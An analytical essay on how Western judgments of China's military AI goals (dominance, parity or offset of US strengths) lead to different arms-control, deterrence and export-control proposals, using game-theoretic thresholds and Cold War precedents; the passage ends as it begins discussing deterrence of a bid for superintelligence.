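# How Western judgments of China's military AI aims shape arms-control proposals

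## China's military AI programme, three readings of its aims, and the tools of arms control

Xi Jinping commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission. He wants the PLA to use artificial intelligence (AI) at every level of its work, from managing warehouse stock to choosing targets. Western analysts agree that this effort is large but disagree about its purpose. Some think China wants to surpass the US military, some think it wants to catch up, and others think it is looking for cheap ways to cripple a stronger opponent. The disagreement matters because each judgment tends to come with a different recommendation: outcompete China, negotiate restraint with it, or rule out a few especially dangerous uses of AI.

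### What the PLA is building

The PLA calls the effort "intelligentization" (智能化) and treats it as the last of three stages of modernization. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Stokes (2024) defined mechanization as fielding modern equipment, informatization as linking that equipment through networks, and intelligentization as adding AI and related technologies such as big data. The PLA declared mechanization complete in 2020. It aims to speed up work on all the stages together by 2027, finish most of its modernization by 2035, and be a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Xi was still pressing for this in late July 2026, when he told a meeting of party leaders that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance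 use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

Four uses of AI account for most of the known work. The first is intelligence analysis, the use best suited to existing AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organization RAND, describes published PLA research on spotting small targets in drone footage, telling one radar mode from another and cleaning up underwater images. The second is decision support, in which software turns such information into options for a commander. Two writers from a PLA air defence brigade have described a system in which headquarters posts a live list of targets and software assigns a weapon to each, much as a delivery app matches orders to riders.

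Uncrewed systems attract the most attention. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported on tests at the National University of Defense Technology in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. Such displays should be treated with some caution. The Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes the AI features on show at China's main air show in 2024 as either promises about the future or modest tools for narrow jobs. Uncrewed systems that Chinese firms advertised as using AI generally still needed a person to set the targets in advance, steer remotely or provide extensive guidance. The use of AI in cyber operations was further along. By 2024 hackers with links to the Chinese state were using it to scout networks, help trick people and refine the commands they ran.

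### Three readings of the aim

The dominance reading holds that the PLA wants military AI superior to that of the United States. Its supporters can quote Chinese sources. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, has written that AI and related technologies should create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, found Chinese analysts hoping for "overtaking on a curve", a motor-racing phrase for using a change of technology to pass the leader. The Department of War treats such language as part of a larger ambition to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation, and writes that China "seeks to dominate" emerging technologies with military promise. But a country can want to lead the world in a technology without expecting to field the stronger army, so this reading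 most needs support where it infers the second from the first.

On the parity reading, the PLA mainly wants to catch up, so that it never has to fight an opponent a generation ahead of it. Much of what Chinese officers write sounds worried. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to set out the obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw facing their own side. China also has a defensive motive. Yuan describes Chinese concern that American AI could help find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and so threaten its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Department of War also lists "strategic counterbalance" against the United States among the PLA's goals for 2027, which does not require a lead. The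 weakness of this reading is that a country that is behind will write about catching up whatever it means to do afterwards.

Stokes sets out the logic of the offset reading, which holds that the PLA uses AI selectively to cancel particular US strengths. The US military draws much of its power from the networks that connect its ships, aircraft, satellites and supply lines, but each link is also a weak point. An attacker who cuts the right links can neutralize the force without beating it ship by ship, and the PLA's concept for doing this is "multidomain precision warfare". AI is useful here because finding the weak links during a battle requires processing information faster than people can. Two other PLA interests are consistent with this reading: cheap drones in large numbers, and "assassin's mace" weapons, which are supposed to win by surprise. Offset is a method rather than an end state,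 though, so a PLA that used AI to cut American satellite links could be pursuing either dominance or parity.

### Why the record permits all three

Wang and colleagues describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as "matching or exceeding" US military capabilities by mid-century, a phrase that covers both parity and dominance. It seems to be their interpretation of Xi's formula, which calls for a world-class force without naming a rival. Elsewhere in the study, they report that the PLA hopes for a low-cost asymmetric advantage, which fits the offset reading, and for a historic chance to leapfrog the United States, which again sounds like dominance.

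They had not set out to settle the question. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries that appeared between January 2024 and July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals, the official newspaper *PLA Daily* and state television, along with statements by senior officers. What they found was a preoccupation with "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers are working on four parts of the problem:

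- putting AI into each step of the chain
- merging information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace
- getting many uncrewed systems to cooperate
- moving data quickly and reliably enough for the rest to work

Logistics was the other big theme, with better evidence of actual use. Units in several regions reported using AI to manage supplies. Wang and colleagues found only concepts in the PLA's publications for speeding up combat decisions or coordinating many machines, with no concrete applications or results.

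PLA writers worried about scarce battlefield data, officers who do not understand AI, false outputs and enemy tampering. They wrote little about how a crisis might escalate, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. Wang and colleagues could not tell why. The PLA may not take these dangers seriously, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may regard some of them as a matter for civilian researchers.

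The study acknowledges that some articles were available only as abstracts, that there was no good way to judge which articles mattered, and that academic research may not reflect what military units do. Its most useful finding for inferring intent may be that the PLA's priorities in AI do not differ markedly from those of other militaries. Any large military would like faster targeting and better supply, whether it hoped to lead, to catch up or to sabotage.

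### Why intent is hard to observe

Reading more PLA writings is of limited help, because they mix doctrine, advocacy and commentary. *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, is close to doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats the 2020 edition as a decisive turn that made intelligentized warfare the PLA's main picture of future conflict. Yet *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, September 2021) reported that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. The theorists it drew on were closer to enthusiasts, and one expected *Star Wars* to become reality. Bassler and Noon called these writings non-authoritative. An analyst who quotes them as PLA policy will easily find support for the view that China seeks dominance.

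Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and counted those insisting that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Everything in the newspaper requires official approval, so Lim treats the counts as evidence of the institution's authorized position, not of officers' private beliefs. This evidence is useful, but it does not show what the PLA would let a machine decide in a war it was losing.

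Money and hardware would be better evidence, but China discloses little about either. It does not announce its spending on military procurement or research. The Department of War estimates that China's total defence spending in 2024 was between $304 billion and $377 billion, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion. The gap between the low and high estimates is nearly a third of the announced budget. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* still relied on estimates by a Washington consultancy.

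Fielded AI is harder to count than money because much of it is software, which, as Stokes pointed out, is hard to observe in satellite images. Even a complete inventory would not settle the argument over China's aims, since a drone swarm is useful to a military with any of the three.

### The policy tools

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack because the attack would fail or do the rival more harm than good. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which set out to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, is an example that uses military AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues for "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to buy in bulk, as a way to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

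Denial means keeping a rival from acquiring a capability. It differs from "deterrence by denial", which means convincing an attacker that it would fail. The main example of denial is US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, which have been only partly effective. The Department of War judged that limited access to these chips held back China's AI sector in 2024. But it also reported that the Chinese company Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

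Arms control means agreed limits on developing, fielding or using weapons, or on particular features of them. One example would be a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Stokes described China's official policy on regulating such weapons as ambiguous, which leaves China room to build them if the technology matures.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. For instance, the two militaries might exchange selected information about how they test AI systems, as Stokes proposed for early talks with Beijing. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what a country may have or do. Because confidence-building measures impose no such limits, they are easier to agree on but achieve less. They also avoid much of the difficulty of verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping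 to a limit.

An application limit prohibits one defined use of AI without restricting the rest of the technology. The best-known example would require humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. Such a rule is a narrow form of arms control when two governments agree on it, but a government can also adopt one on its own.

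Arms control can be discussed through two channels. Track I is official talks between governments. In 2024 the US and Chinese militaries held talks on defence policy, on safety at sea and in the air, and on communication in a crisis, though the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defense secretary that November. Track II is unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their governments but can discuss subjects that officials avoid. Wang and colleagues suggest using either channel to discuss the dangers that PLA journals neglect, such as escalation and loss of control.

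The table pairs each reading with the proposals that people commonly attach to it. This pairing needs testing, and there is already some reason to doubt it. In the same testimony, Stokes described PLA strategy largely in offset terms and recommended chip controls, stronger US military AI, international norms and talks with Beijing. The Department of War described China as seeking to dominate, but also promised to open more lines of communication with the PLA.

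| Reading | What the PLA wants from AI | Proposals that commonly go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Military AI superior to that of the United States | Deterrence and denial, such as large drone forces and chip controls |
| Parity | To catch up with the United States | Mutual restraint and confidence-building, such as exchanges about testing |
| Offset | To cancel particular US strengths | Application limits, such as human control over nuclear launch decisions |

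## Why a judgment of intent changes which agreement looks sensible

The link between judgments of China's intent and arms-control proposals rests on an older argument about what causes wars. Some scholars think states stumble into war by frightening each other, while others think wars come from failing to stand up to an aggressor early enough. There are historical examples of both mistakes, and the usual way of avoiding one makes the other more likely.

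### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis started from the fact that no world government protects states from each other. Each state has to protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that big could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so it threatened them whatever the British intended.

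The spiral model describes what happens when leaders overlook this. A state arms out of fear, its frightened rival arms in response, and the first state treats that response as proof of hostility. Jervis cites the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming to be a target of the treaty should remember the Bible's remark about guilty people who run when nobody is chasing them. By that logic, a Soviet complaint about NATO could only be evidence of Soviet guilt.

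In the deterrence model, the opposite mistake, making concessions, leads to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes how this happens. A state makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state finally decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. The standard case is British policy in the 1930s. British leaders thought Hitler had limited and partly legitimate grievances, and their policy would have been suitable if they had been right.

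Applied to China, the deterrence model supports the proposals that go with the dominance reading, such as building up, standing firm and conceding little. The spiral model supports the restraint and reassurance that go with the parity reading. But history doesn't show which mistake is more common. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis used 1914 to illustrate the dangers of threats and 1939 to illustrate the dangers of conciliation, but added in a note that neither war closely fits its model.

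The handout adds that concessions are most dangerous when a rival knows it is an aggressor, because it will then assume that the other side knows this too and is giving way out of weakness. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not see itself as one. This matters for China because Chinese officials regard using force to unify with Taiwan as a matter of national security. An American who considers such an attack plain aggression could be right and still misjudge how Beijing would interpret a concession.

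### How a state could show what it wants

In *Fear Factor* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Glaser sorts states by motive. "Greedy", or expansionist, states want more territory, status or influence for reasons other than safety. Security-seeking states want safety, though they may arm heavily or even seize land to get it. The usual advice is to deter an expansionist state. A security-seeking state is harder to deal with, because the United States would want to deter it without making it more afraid.

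Knowing whether the other state is trustworthy would help. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) works out when a state can show its motives through a costly signal, an act that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to imitate. On Kydd's account, reassurance can work if trustworthy states will run greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with numbers. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is a security-seeker or an expansionist. If neither cooperates, both get 0. A player of either type who cooperates alone loses 1. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player's cooperation, and for an expansionist these two payoffs are reversed.

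The players then meet a second time, and what they have learned about each other depends on how much was at stake in the first meeting. If the stakes were tiny, an expansionist would cooperate too, in order to win trust and exploit it later. If they were very large, even a security-seeker would be afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes is a range of stakes at which only security-seekers cooperate, so cooperating reveals that a player is one. Kydd claims that this range always exists, however little the players trust each other at first. "Offensive realists", who think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions, doubt that it occurs often in practice.

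Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Signals worked roughly as Kydd expected. Security-seekers made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves when first-round stakes were highest, but fewer than 60% when they were lowest, so cooperation at low stakes revealed little. Pairs of security-seekers did best in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a security-seeker, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes.

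Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and distrust still hindered it. Students playing for a dollar are weak evidence of how the Central Military Commission would behave, but governments that have spent years preparing to fight each other probably shouldn't expect to cooperate more easily.

### A threshold for restraint

A little algebra shows how a judgment of intent turns into a judgment about a particular agreement. Set the payoff of having no agreement at 0. Let p be the probability that China reciprocates if the United States restrains itself, B the American gain if it does, and L the American loss if it cheats. The expected payoff of restraint is then

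pB − (1 − p)L

which is greater than 0 when

p > L/(L + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If they are equal, restraint is the better choice when the probability p that China reciprocates exceeds 0.5. If the loss is three times the gain, p has to exceed 0.75.

China's intent is only evidence about p, and for some agreements it is weak evidence. An expansionist government may keep an agreement that suits it, and a frightened one may break an agreement because it suspects the Americans of breaking it first.

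The table shows how two imaginary analysts would assess four agreements. One thinks the PLA seeks dominance and sets p at 0.2, while the other thinks it seeks parity and sets p at 0.8. For simplicity, each analyst uses the same p for all four agreements. All the numbers, including the gains and losses, are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Agreement | B | L | Threshold for p | Expected payoff if p = 0.2 | Expected payoff if p = 0.8 |
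|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad limit on military AI | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | −6.6 | +0.6 |
| The same limit with verification | 3 | 1.8 | 0.375 | −0.84 | +2.04 |
| Confidence-building measure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Pledge of human control over nuclear launch | 3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | +0.44 | +2.36 |

L is large for the broad limit because a country that secretly kept building could gain a lead that would take years to close. The pessimist would refuse the limit. The optimist, with p at 0.8, would expect little gain from it and would refuse it if p were 0.7, so someone can think quite well of China's intentions and still oppose a sweeping agreement.

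Verification reduces the loss from cheating, because if inspectors discover it early, the United States can respond before it has fallen far behind. In the example, L drops from 9 to 1.8 and the threshold halves. This wouldn't persuade the pessimist, but an analyst who put p at 0.5 would go from expecting a loss of 3 to expecting a gain of 0.6. These figures assume that a limit on military software can be verified, which is a separate question. In a 1978 article, Jervis suggested breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, which has a similar effect because neither side can lose much at any step.

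The confidence-building measure has nearly as high a threshold as the verified limit. Such measures risk little but also gain little, and the threshold depends on the ratio of the two. They are probably easier in practice because a mistake does little harm. A pessimist who is talked into such a measure expects to lose only 0.2.

### Why the nuclear pledge is different

A pledge of human control over nuclear launch is the only one of the four that both analysts would accept. The United States would lose little if China cheated, because it has good reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever China does. China would be taking a frightening risk by handing the decision to a machine, and would gain little advantage over the United States. If China kept the pledge, both countries would gain a lot, because an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both. So even an analyst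 who thought China had a nine-in-ten chance of cheating should favor signing.

Jervis accepted in 1991 that a highly aggressive adversary reduces what arms control can do, but argued that some common interest survives even then. For example, the two sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas even though they were trying to destroy each other. Nuclear weapons enlarge the common interest because both sides need to avoid all-out war.

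There are reasons to be less impressed by the pledge. B should count only the danger that the pledge removes. If China would have kept humans in control anyway, the pledge changes little and B might be closer to 0.2, which would put the threshold at 0.5. An analyst who thought automated launch gave a country a real military advantage would also put L higher. And if an expansionist would willingly sign, signing reveals very little about intent. By Kydd's logic, agreements that are safest to make with a distrusted rival tend to be poor tests of whether to trust it.

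Another objection, from deterrence theory, is that arms control could make leaders more willing to start small fights. Leaders are cautious in a crisis partly because they fear losing control of events, and they might be less cautious if arms control removed that fear. Jervis took this objection seriously but thought the problem would arise "at a certain distant point", and he doubted that arms control could ever bring the danger of unwanted escalation close to zero.

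### Why people with the same p can disagree

B and L both measure a change from having no agreement, so they depend on how bad an analyst thinks having no agreement would be. Suppose an analyst believes that unrestrained competition in military AI is itself dangerous, and so lowers the value of having no agreement by 1. An agreement that works then looks better by comparison, so B for the broad limit rises from 3 to 4. Being cheated looks less bad, so L falls from 9 to 8. The threshold drops from 0.75 to about 0.67. Two analysts who both put p at 0.7 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the broad limit without disagreeing about China.

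AI also makes L unusually hard to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) points out that military planners are uncertain both about how a rival will use existing AI and about how powerful later AI will be. The second uncertainty has, if anything, grown since 2018. A planner who cannot rule out that cheating would give China a decisive lead will use a very large L, and a large enough L makes almost any p too low.

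### Extending the formula to the offset reading

A single value of p suits the dominance and parity readings, which describe what the PLA wants overall. It suits the offset reading badly. If the PLA uses AI selectively against particular American weaknesses, then it should be willing to give up some uses and very unwilling to give up others. Each use i needs its own numbers:

p<sub>i</sub> > L<sub>i</sub>/(L<sub>i</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>).

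One possible agreement would ban using AI to find weak links in an enemy's military networks. On Stokes's account, attacking such links is close to the centre of how the PLA hopes to win, so p might be 0.1, and the United States would lose a lot if China cheated. With B at 3 and L at 6, the threshold is 0.67, far above p, so the ban is not worth trying. Another agreement would ban letting AI carry out attacks on nuclear command systems (the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders control nuclear weapons). China has such systems of its own to protect, so p might be 0.5. With B at 4 and L at 2, the threshold is 0.33, and the ban is worth trying. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate why the offset reading leads people towards application limits.

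This reasoning would hold even if the offset reading were false. A PLA that sought dominance or parity would also value some uses of AI more than others. Anyone who estimates p separately for each use will end up with a list of possible application limits. The offset reading just makes the need for separate estimates more obvious.

### Problems with the three readings

Offset is a method and the other two are goals, so China could use offset to pursue either goal, and the three are not alternatives to choose between. This particular problem would be easy to fix by first asking what level of strength the PLA wants and then how it means to get there.

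A more serious problem is that the spiral and deterrence models are about motives, and a desired level of strength does not reveal a motive, since a state may seek superiority because it is afraid. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) gives the simplest case, in which each of two states feels safe only when its army is the larger one. They will compete without end even though neither wants to expand. Jervis calls the hardest cases "deep" security dilemmas, in which both sides would settle for safety but circumstances prevent them from achieving it. Trying to reassure a state in that position could be as useless as trying to appease an aggressor. So even if an analyst is right that China is motivated by fear, restraint could still be the wrong recommendation.

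A PLA that wanted only parity could also want it for the sake of expansion. China would not need a stronger military than the United States to take Taiwan. It might need only enough strength near the island to deter American intervention. If expansion were the aim, an agreement that locked in parity would help China achieve it.

Whether a motive looks offensive or defensive can also depend on which goal one starts from. According to research that Jervis cited, Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he seems to have wanted that leverage to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks defensive. The same problem arises with PLA writings about AI. An officer may want faster targeting to beat the US Navy, and want to beat the US Navy in order to stop Taiwan from becoming independent. It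 isn't clear which of these should count as the aim.

Glaser argues that many states, probably including China, are both greedy and insecure. This seems more realistic than treating a state as purely one or the other, but it makes policy harder, because restraint may tempt such a state to act on its greed, while a buildup may make it more insecure. In Foreign Affairs, Glaser finds only bad options on Taiwan. Even purely defensive weapons would worry Beijing, because they could make Taiwan more willing to declare independence. Ending the American commitment to defend the island, however, might invite an invasion.

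When choosing an agreement, then, it may be less useful to ask what the PLA wants than to ask, more narrowly, what China would do if the United States held back in this particular respect. The narrower question is directly about p. It is still hard, but an analyst can sometimes answer it without settling the argument about China's ultimate aims.

### What the formula leaves out

Intentions change, and p is only an estimate for the present. Jervis stressed in a 1978 article that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful. Change can also make arms control easier, as when the enormous obstacles to it under Leonid Brezhnev vanished under Mikhail Gorbachev. The PLA's plans run to the middle of the century, a long time to rely on any estimate made in 2026.

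The formula also treats China as a single actor. Party leaders might sign an agreement in good faith while a military laboratory or a regional command quietly ignored it. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. An estimate of p based on what Xi wants will be too high if his subordinates want something else and can get away with it.

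Chinese leaders have their own doubts about the United States, and they face the same calculation. The United States could also gain by cheating, but the formula leaves this out because it compares restraint only with having no agreement. Let D be what the United States would gain by arming while China held back. An American government that took this option seriously would compare restraint with cheating, and its threshold would rise to L/(L + B − D), as long as B is larger than D. With D at 1, the threshold for the broad limit rises from 0.75 to about 0.82.

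Beijing has, or at least thinks it has, some grounds for suspecting the United States. When the Obama administration moved more forces to Asia, Chinese leaders took the move as hostile because they believed the United States already had plenty there for its stated purposes. The Belfer Center policy brief *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain* argues that the American commitment to Taiwan adds to Chinese concerns about US motives in the region.

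These doubts cap p. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China would keep an agreement if it trusted the United States to do the same, no chance if it didn't, and a 50% chance that it has that trust. Then p is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. That is barely enough for the verified limit and far too low for the broad one, which requires 0.75. Even raising the chance of trust to 90% would lift p only to 0.72.

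## If the PLA seeks dominance: deterrence and denial

Analysts who think the PLA wants to surpass the US military usually expect China to break its promises, so they prefer measures that work without China's cooperation, such as building stronger forces and restricting exports. Some want this approach instead of an agreement with China, while others hope these measures will eventually lead to one.

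### What the PLA is trying to buy

Some of the best recent evidence for the dominance reading comes from the PLA's requests for proposal, the notices in which its units invite bids for work. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The same CSET researchers drew on this work in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). They found the PLA commissioning prototypes that steer uncrewed vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships and identify targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also wants deepfake tools and algorithms for targeting satellites. Many of the requests set short deadlines.

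From this they conclude that China is "intent on developing AI to gain military advantage over the United States". *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) had already described the aim as outmatching rivals in future wars. A request for bids is better evidence than a journal article because the buyer intends to spend money, but it doesn't show that the product worked.

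"Military advantage" is a vague term, however, and could mean catching up with the United States or offsetting its strengths. Several of the requests look like attempts to catch up, because they closely resemble Pentagon programmes, including Replicator and an effort to connect the command centres, troops and weapons of all the American services. The work on disabling satellites and tracking American submarines looks more like an attempt to offset American strengths. Bresnick and colleagues expect that China's efforts will keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, and they think the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience.

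They do not argue against agreements with China either, and they call diplomatic exchanges and Track II talks "crucial channels" for shaping norms on military AI. They also want the Pentagon to buy AI faster, teach its operators where AI goes wrong and work more closely with the leading AI companies. They worry about miscalculation because the PLA may lean on decision-support software to make up for inexperienced officers, and an enemy could feed that software false information, with unpredictable results in a crisis.

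The Department of War takes a similar view of the PLA and proposes a similar mix of responses. It reports that the PLA measures itself against the United States as its "strong enemy". The department promises to strengthen deterrence, but says the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". It also proposes military talks, while recognising that China may cancel them, as it has repeatedly done to punish American behaviour.

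### The 2021 commission: no treaty, but a pledge

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its 2021 final report included an arms-control chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, which opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

The commission objected to a ban because governments had not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and because nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code inside the weapons, which no military was likely to allow. It also argued that Chinese and Russian commitments "likely would be empty ones", a phrase that the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* singled out, so a ban would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons without restraining their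 adversaries. Only this last objection depends on a judgment about China. Even if China were entirely trustworthy, governments would still have to agree on a definition, and the lack of verification would still matter unless Washington was sure that China could be trusted.

Yet the commission also urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press China and Russia to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises either. The two positions are compatible because Chinese cheating on a ban would harm the United States much more than cheating on the pledge, which only restated existing American policy.

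The commission's further reason was that countries have less incentive to build risky launch systems when they are confident their rivals are not building them. It called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but the situation seems closer to an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check is worthless. A promise can help in an assurance game because neither side wants to break it.

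It was less certain whether China saw the matter this way. The commission conceded that a government might automate its launch decisions because it trusted machines more than humans to carry them out, and that a political agreement probably couldn't fix that. It still thought the offer was worth making, because a refusal would draw attention to the refusing country's dangerous behaviour.

The commission defended dialogue with China on similar grounds, and its proposals required little trust in Beijing. The United States had regular talks with Russia on strategic stability, but China had resisted similar talks for nearly a decade. The commission wanted to use such talks to stress the danger of fielding unsafe systems and to discuss how a conventional war might escalate. It hoped confidence-building measures would follow, and it wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop ways to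 verify future limits.

### Pressure as a route to an agreement

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, he argues for "maximum pressure" on China's access to American technology. His goal is an eventual agreement on AI safety.

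McGuire accepts that a terrorist group that used AI to make a biological weapon could threaten both the United States and China, and that dealing with this danger will eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind. He puts China eight months behind the United States in AI, close enough for its leaders to believe they can catch up, and he thinks they treat safety talks as a way to get the technology they need. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, he writes, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

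McGuire finds the same attitude among leading PLA strategists. They have described arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never had a scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. McGuire says nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, then produced a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. He approves of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons but doesn't think it can serve as a model, because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

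This leaves the United States with three options:

- loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then behaves well
- tighten export controls until China faces a wide and growing gap
- keep present policy and wait for an AI disaster to change Chinese minds

McGuire chooses the second. He says Chinese companies can now buy some American chips, rent others through cloud services, smuggle more through third countries and use American tools to make their own. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year, so closing these loopholes would hurt China. He claims doing so could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

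He argues that a China that far behind would start to see American AI as a serious threat and would want negotiations that put even modest limits on it. China would have little leverage, so it would have to accept limits of its own. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to catch cheating and would fear the punishment. In the meantime, the two governments could hold talks if they stuck to safety and kept export controls off the agenda. On this view, the United States can raise p.

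McGuire's own evidence makes the last steps doubtful. If PLA strategists believe that concessions weakened the Soviet Union, a weaker China has a reason to hold out. They would also see an American offer made from a two-year lead as a perfect example of a great power using arms control to protect its advantage. And it isn't clear why Washington would accept limits on its own AI when it least needed to.

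The Cold War offers mixed support for McGuire's theory. The 1963 agreements did not limit either side's arsenal, and the first limits on missile numbers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. This history supports McGuire's theory no better than it supports the theory that rivals negotiate as equals.

### Denial instead of an agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the purpose of export controls is to make arms control unnecessary. They think that China wants an international agreement on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it, so China would speed up while everyone else slowed down.

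This is nearly the opposite of McGuire's account, in which China avoids limits because it hopes to catch up. Both accounts can be true if China favours agreements that bind only other countries. But then both refusals and offers from China would count as evidence of bad faith, which is uncomfortably close to Acheson's reasoning about Soviet complaints. An analyst who argues this way should be able to name some Chinese behaviour that would count against the dominance reading.

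Dodge and Hochberg's better argument is that limits on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign with no visible change. A country's strength in AI depends on computing time, engineers, electricity and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and they think inspectors could not usefully check or cap any of these. They also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

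So they want the United States and its allies to cut China off from chips, cloud services, software, designs and expertise. They cite independent estimates that the West's control over these chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could achieve ten. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing these estimates. They admit that current enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations trying to reach such chips through the cloud.

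That admission weakens their claim that arms control is hopeless. To enforce a policy of denial, the United States has to know where the chips are. If it could track them well enough, it would also have part of what it needs to verify a limit on computing power, though it would still have to find out about chips that China makes itself.

Other opponents rely more on doubts that the United States would detect or admit cheating. Sean Durns, in the *Washington Examiner*'s *No to an AI armistice with China*, lists Chinese lies on subjects from COVID-19 to spy balloons, but he adds that Washington would probably miss a violation. Starting about fifteen years ago, China broke up much of the American spy network on its territory. Durns also argues that politicians who have supported an agreement are reluctant to admit that it is failing. Both problems are reasons to expect a large loss from cheating,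 however likely China is to cheat. Better intelligence could reduce that loss even if China's intentions did not change.

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed another kind of deterrence. Their proposal concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Such AI would be far more advanced than the drones and targeting software the PLA is buying now.

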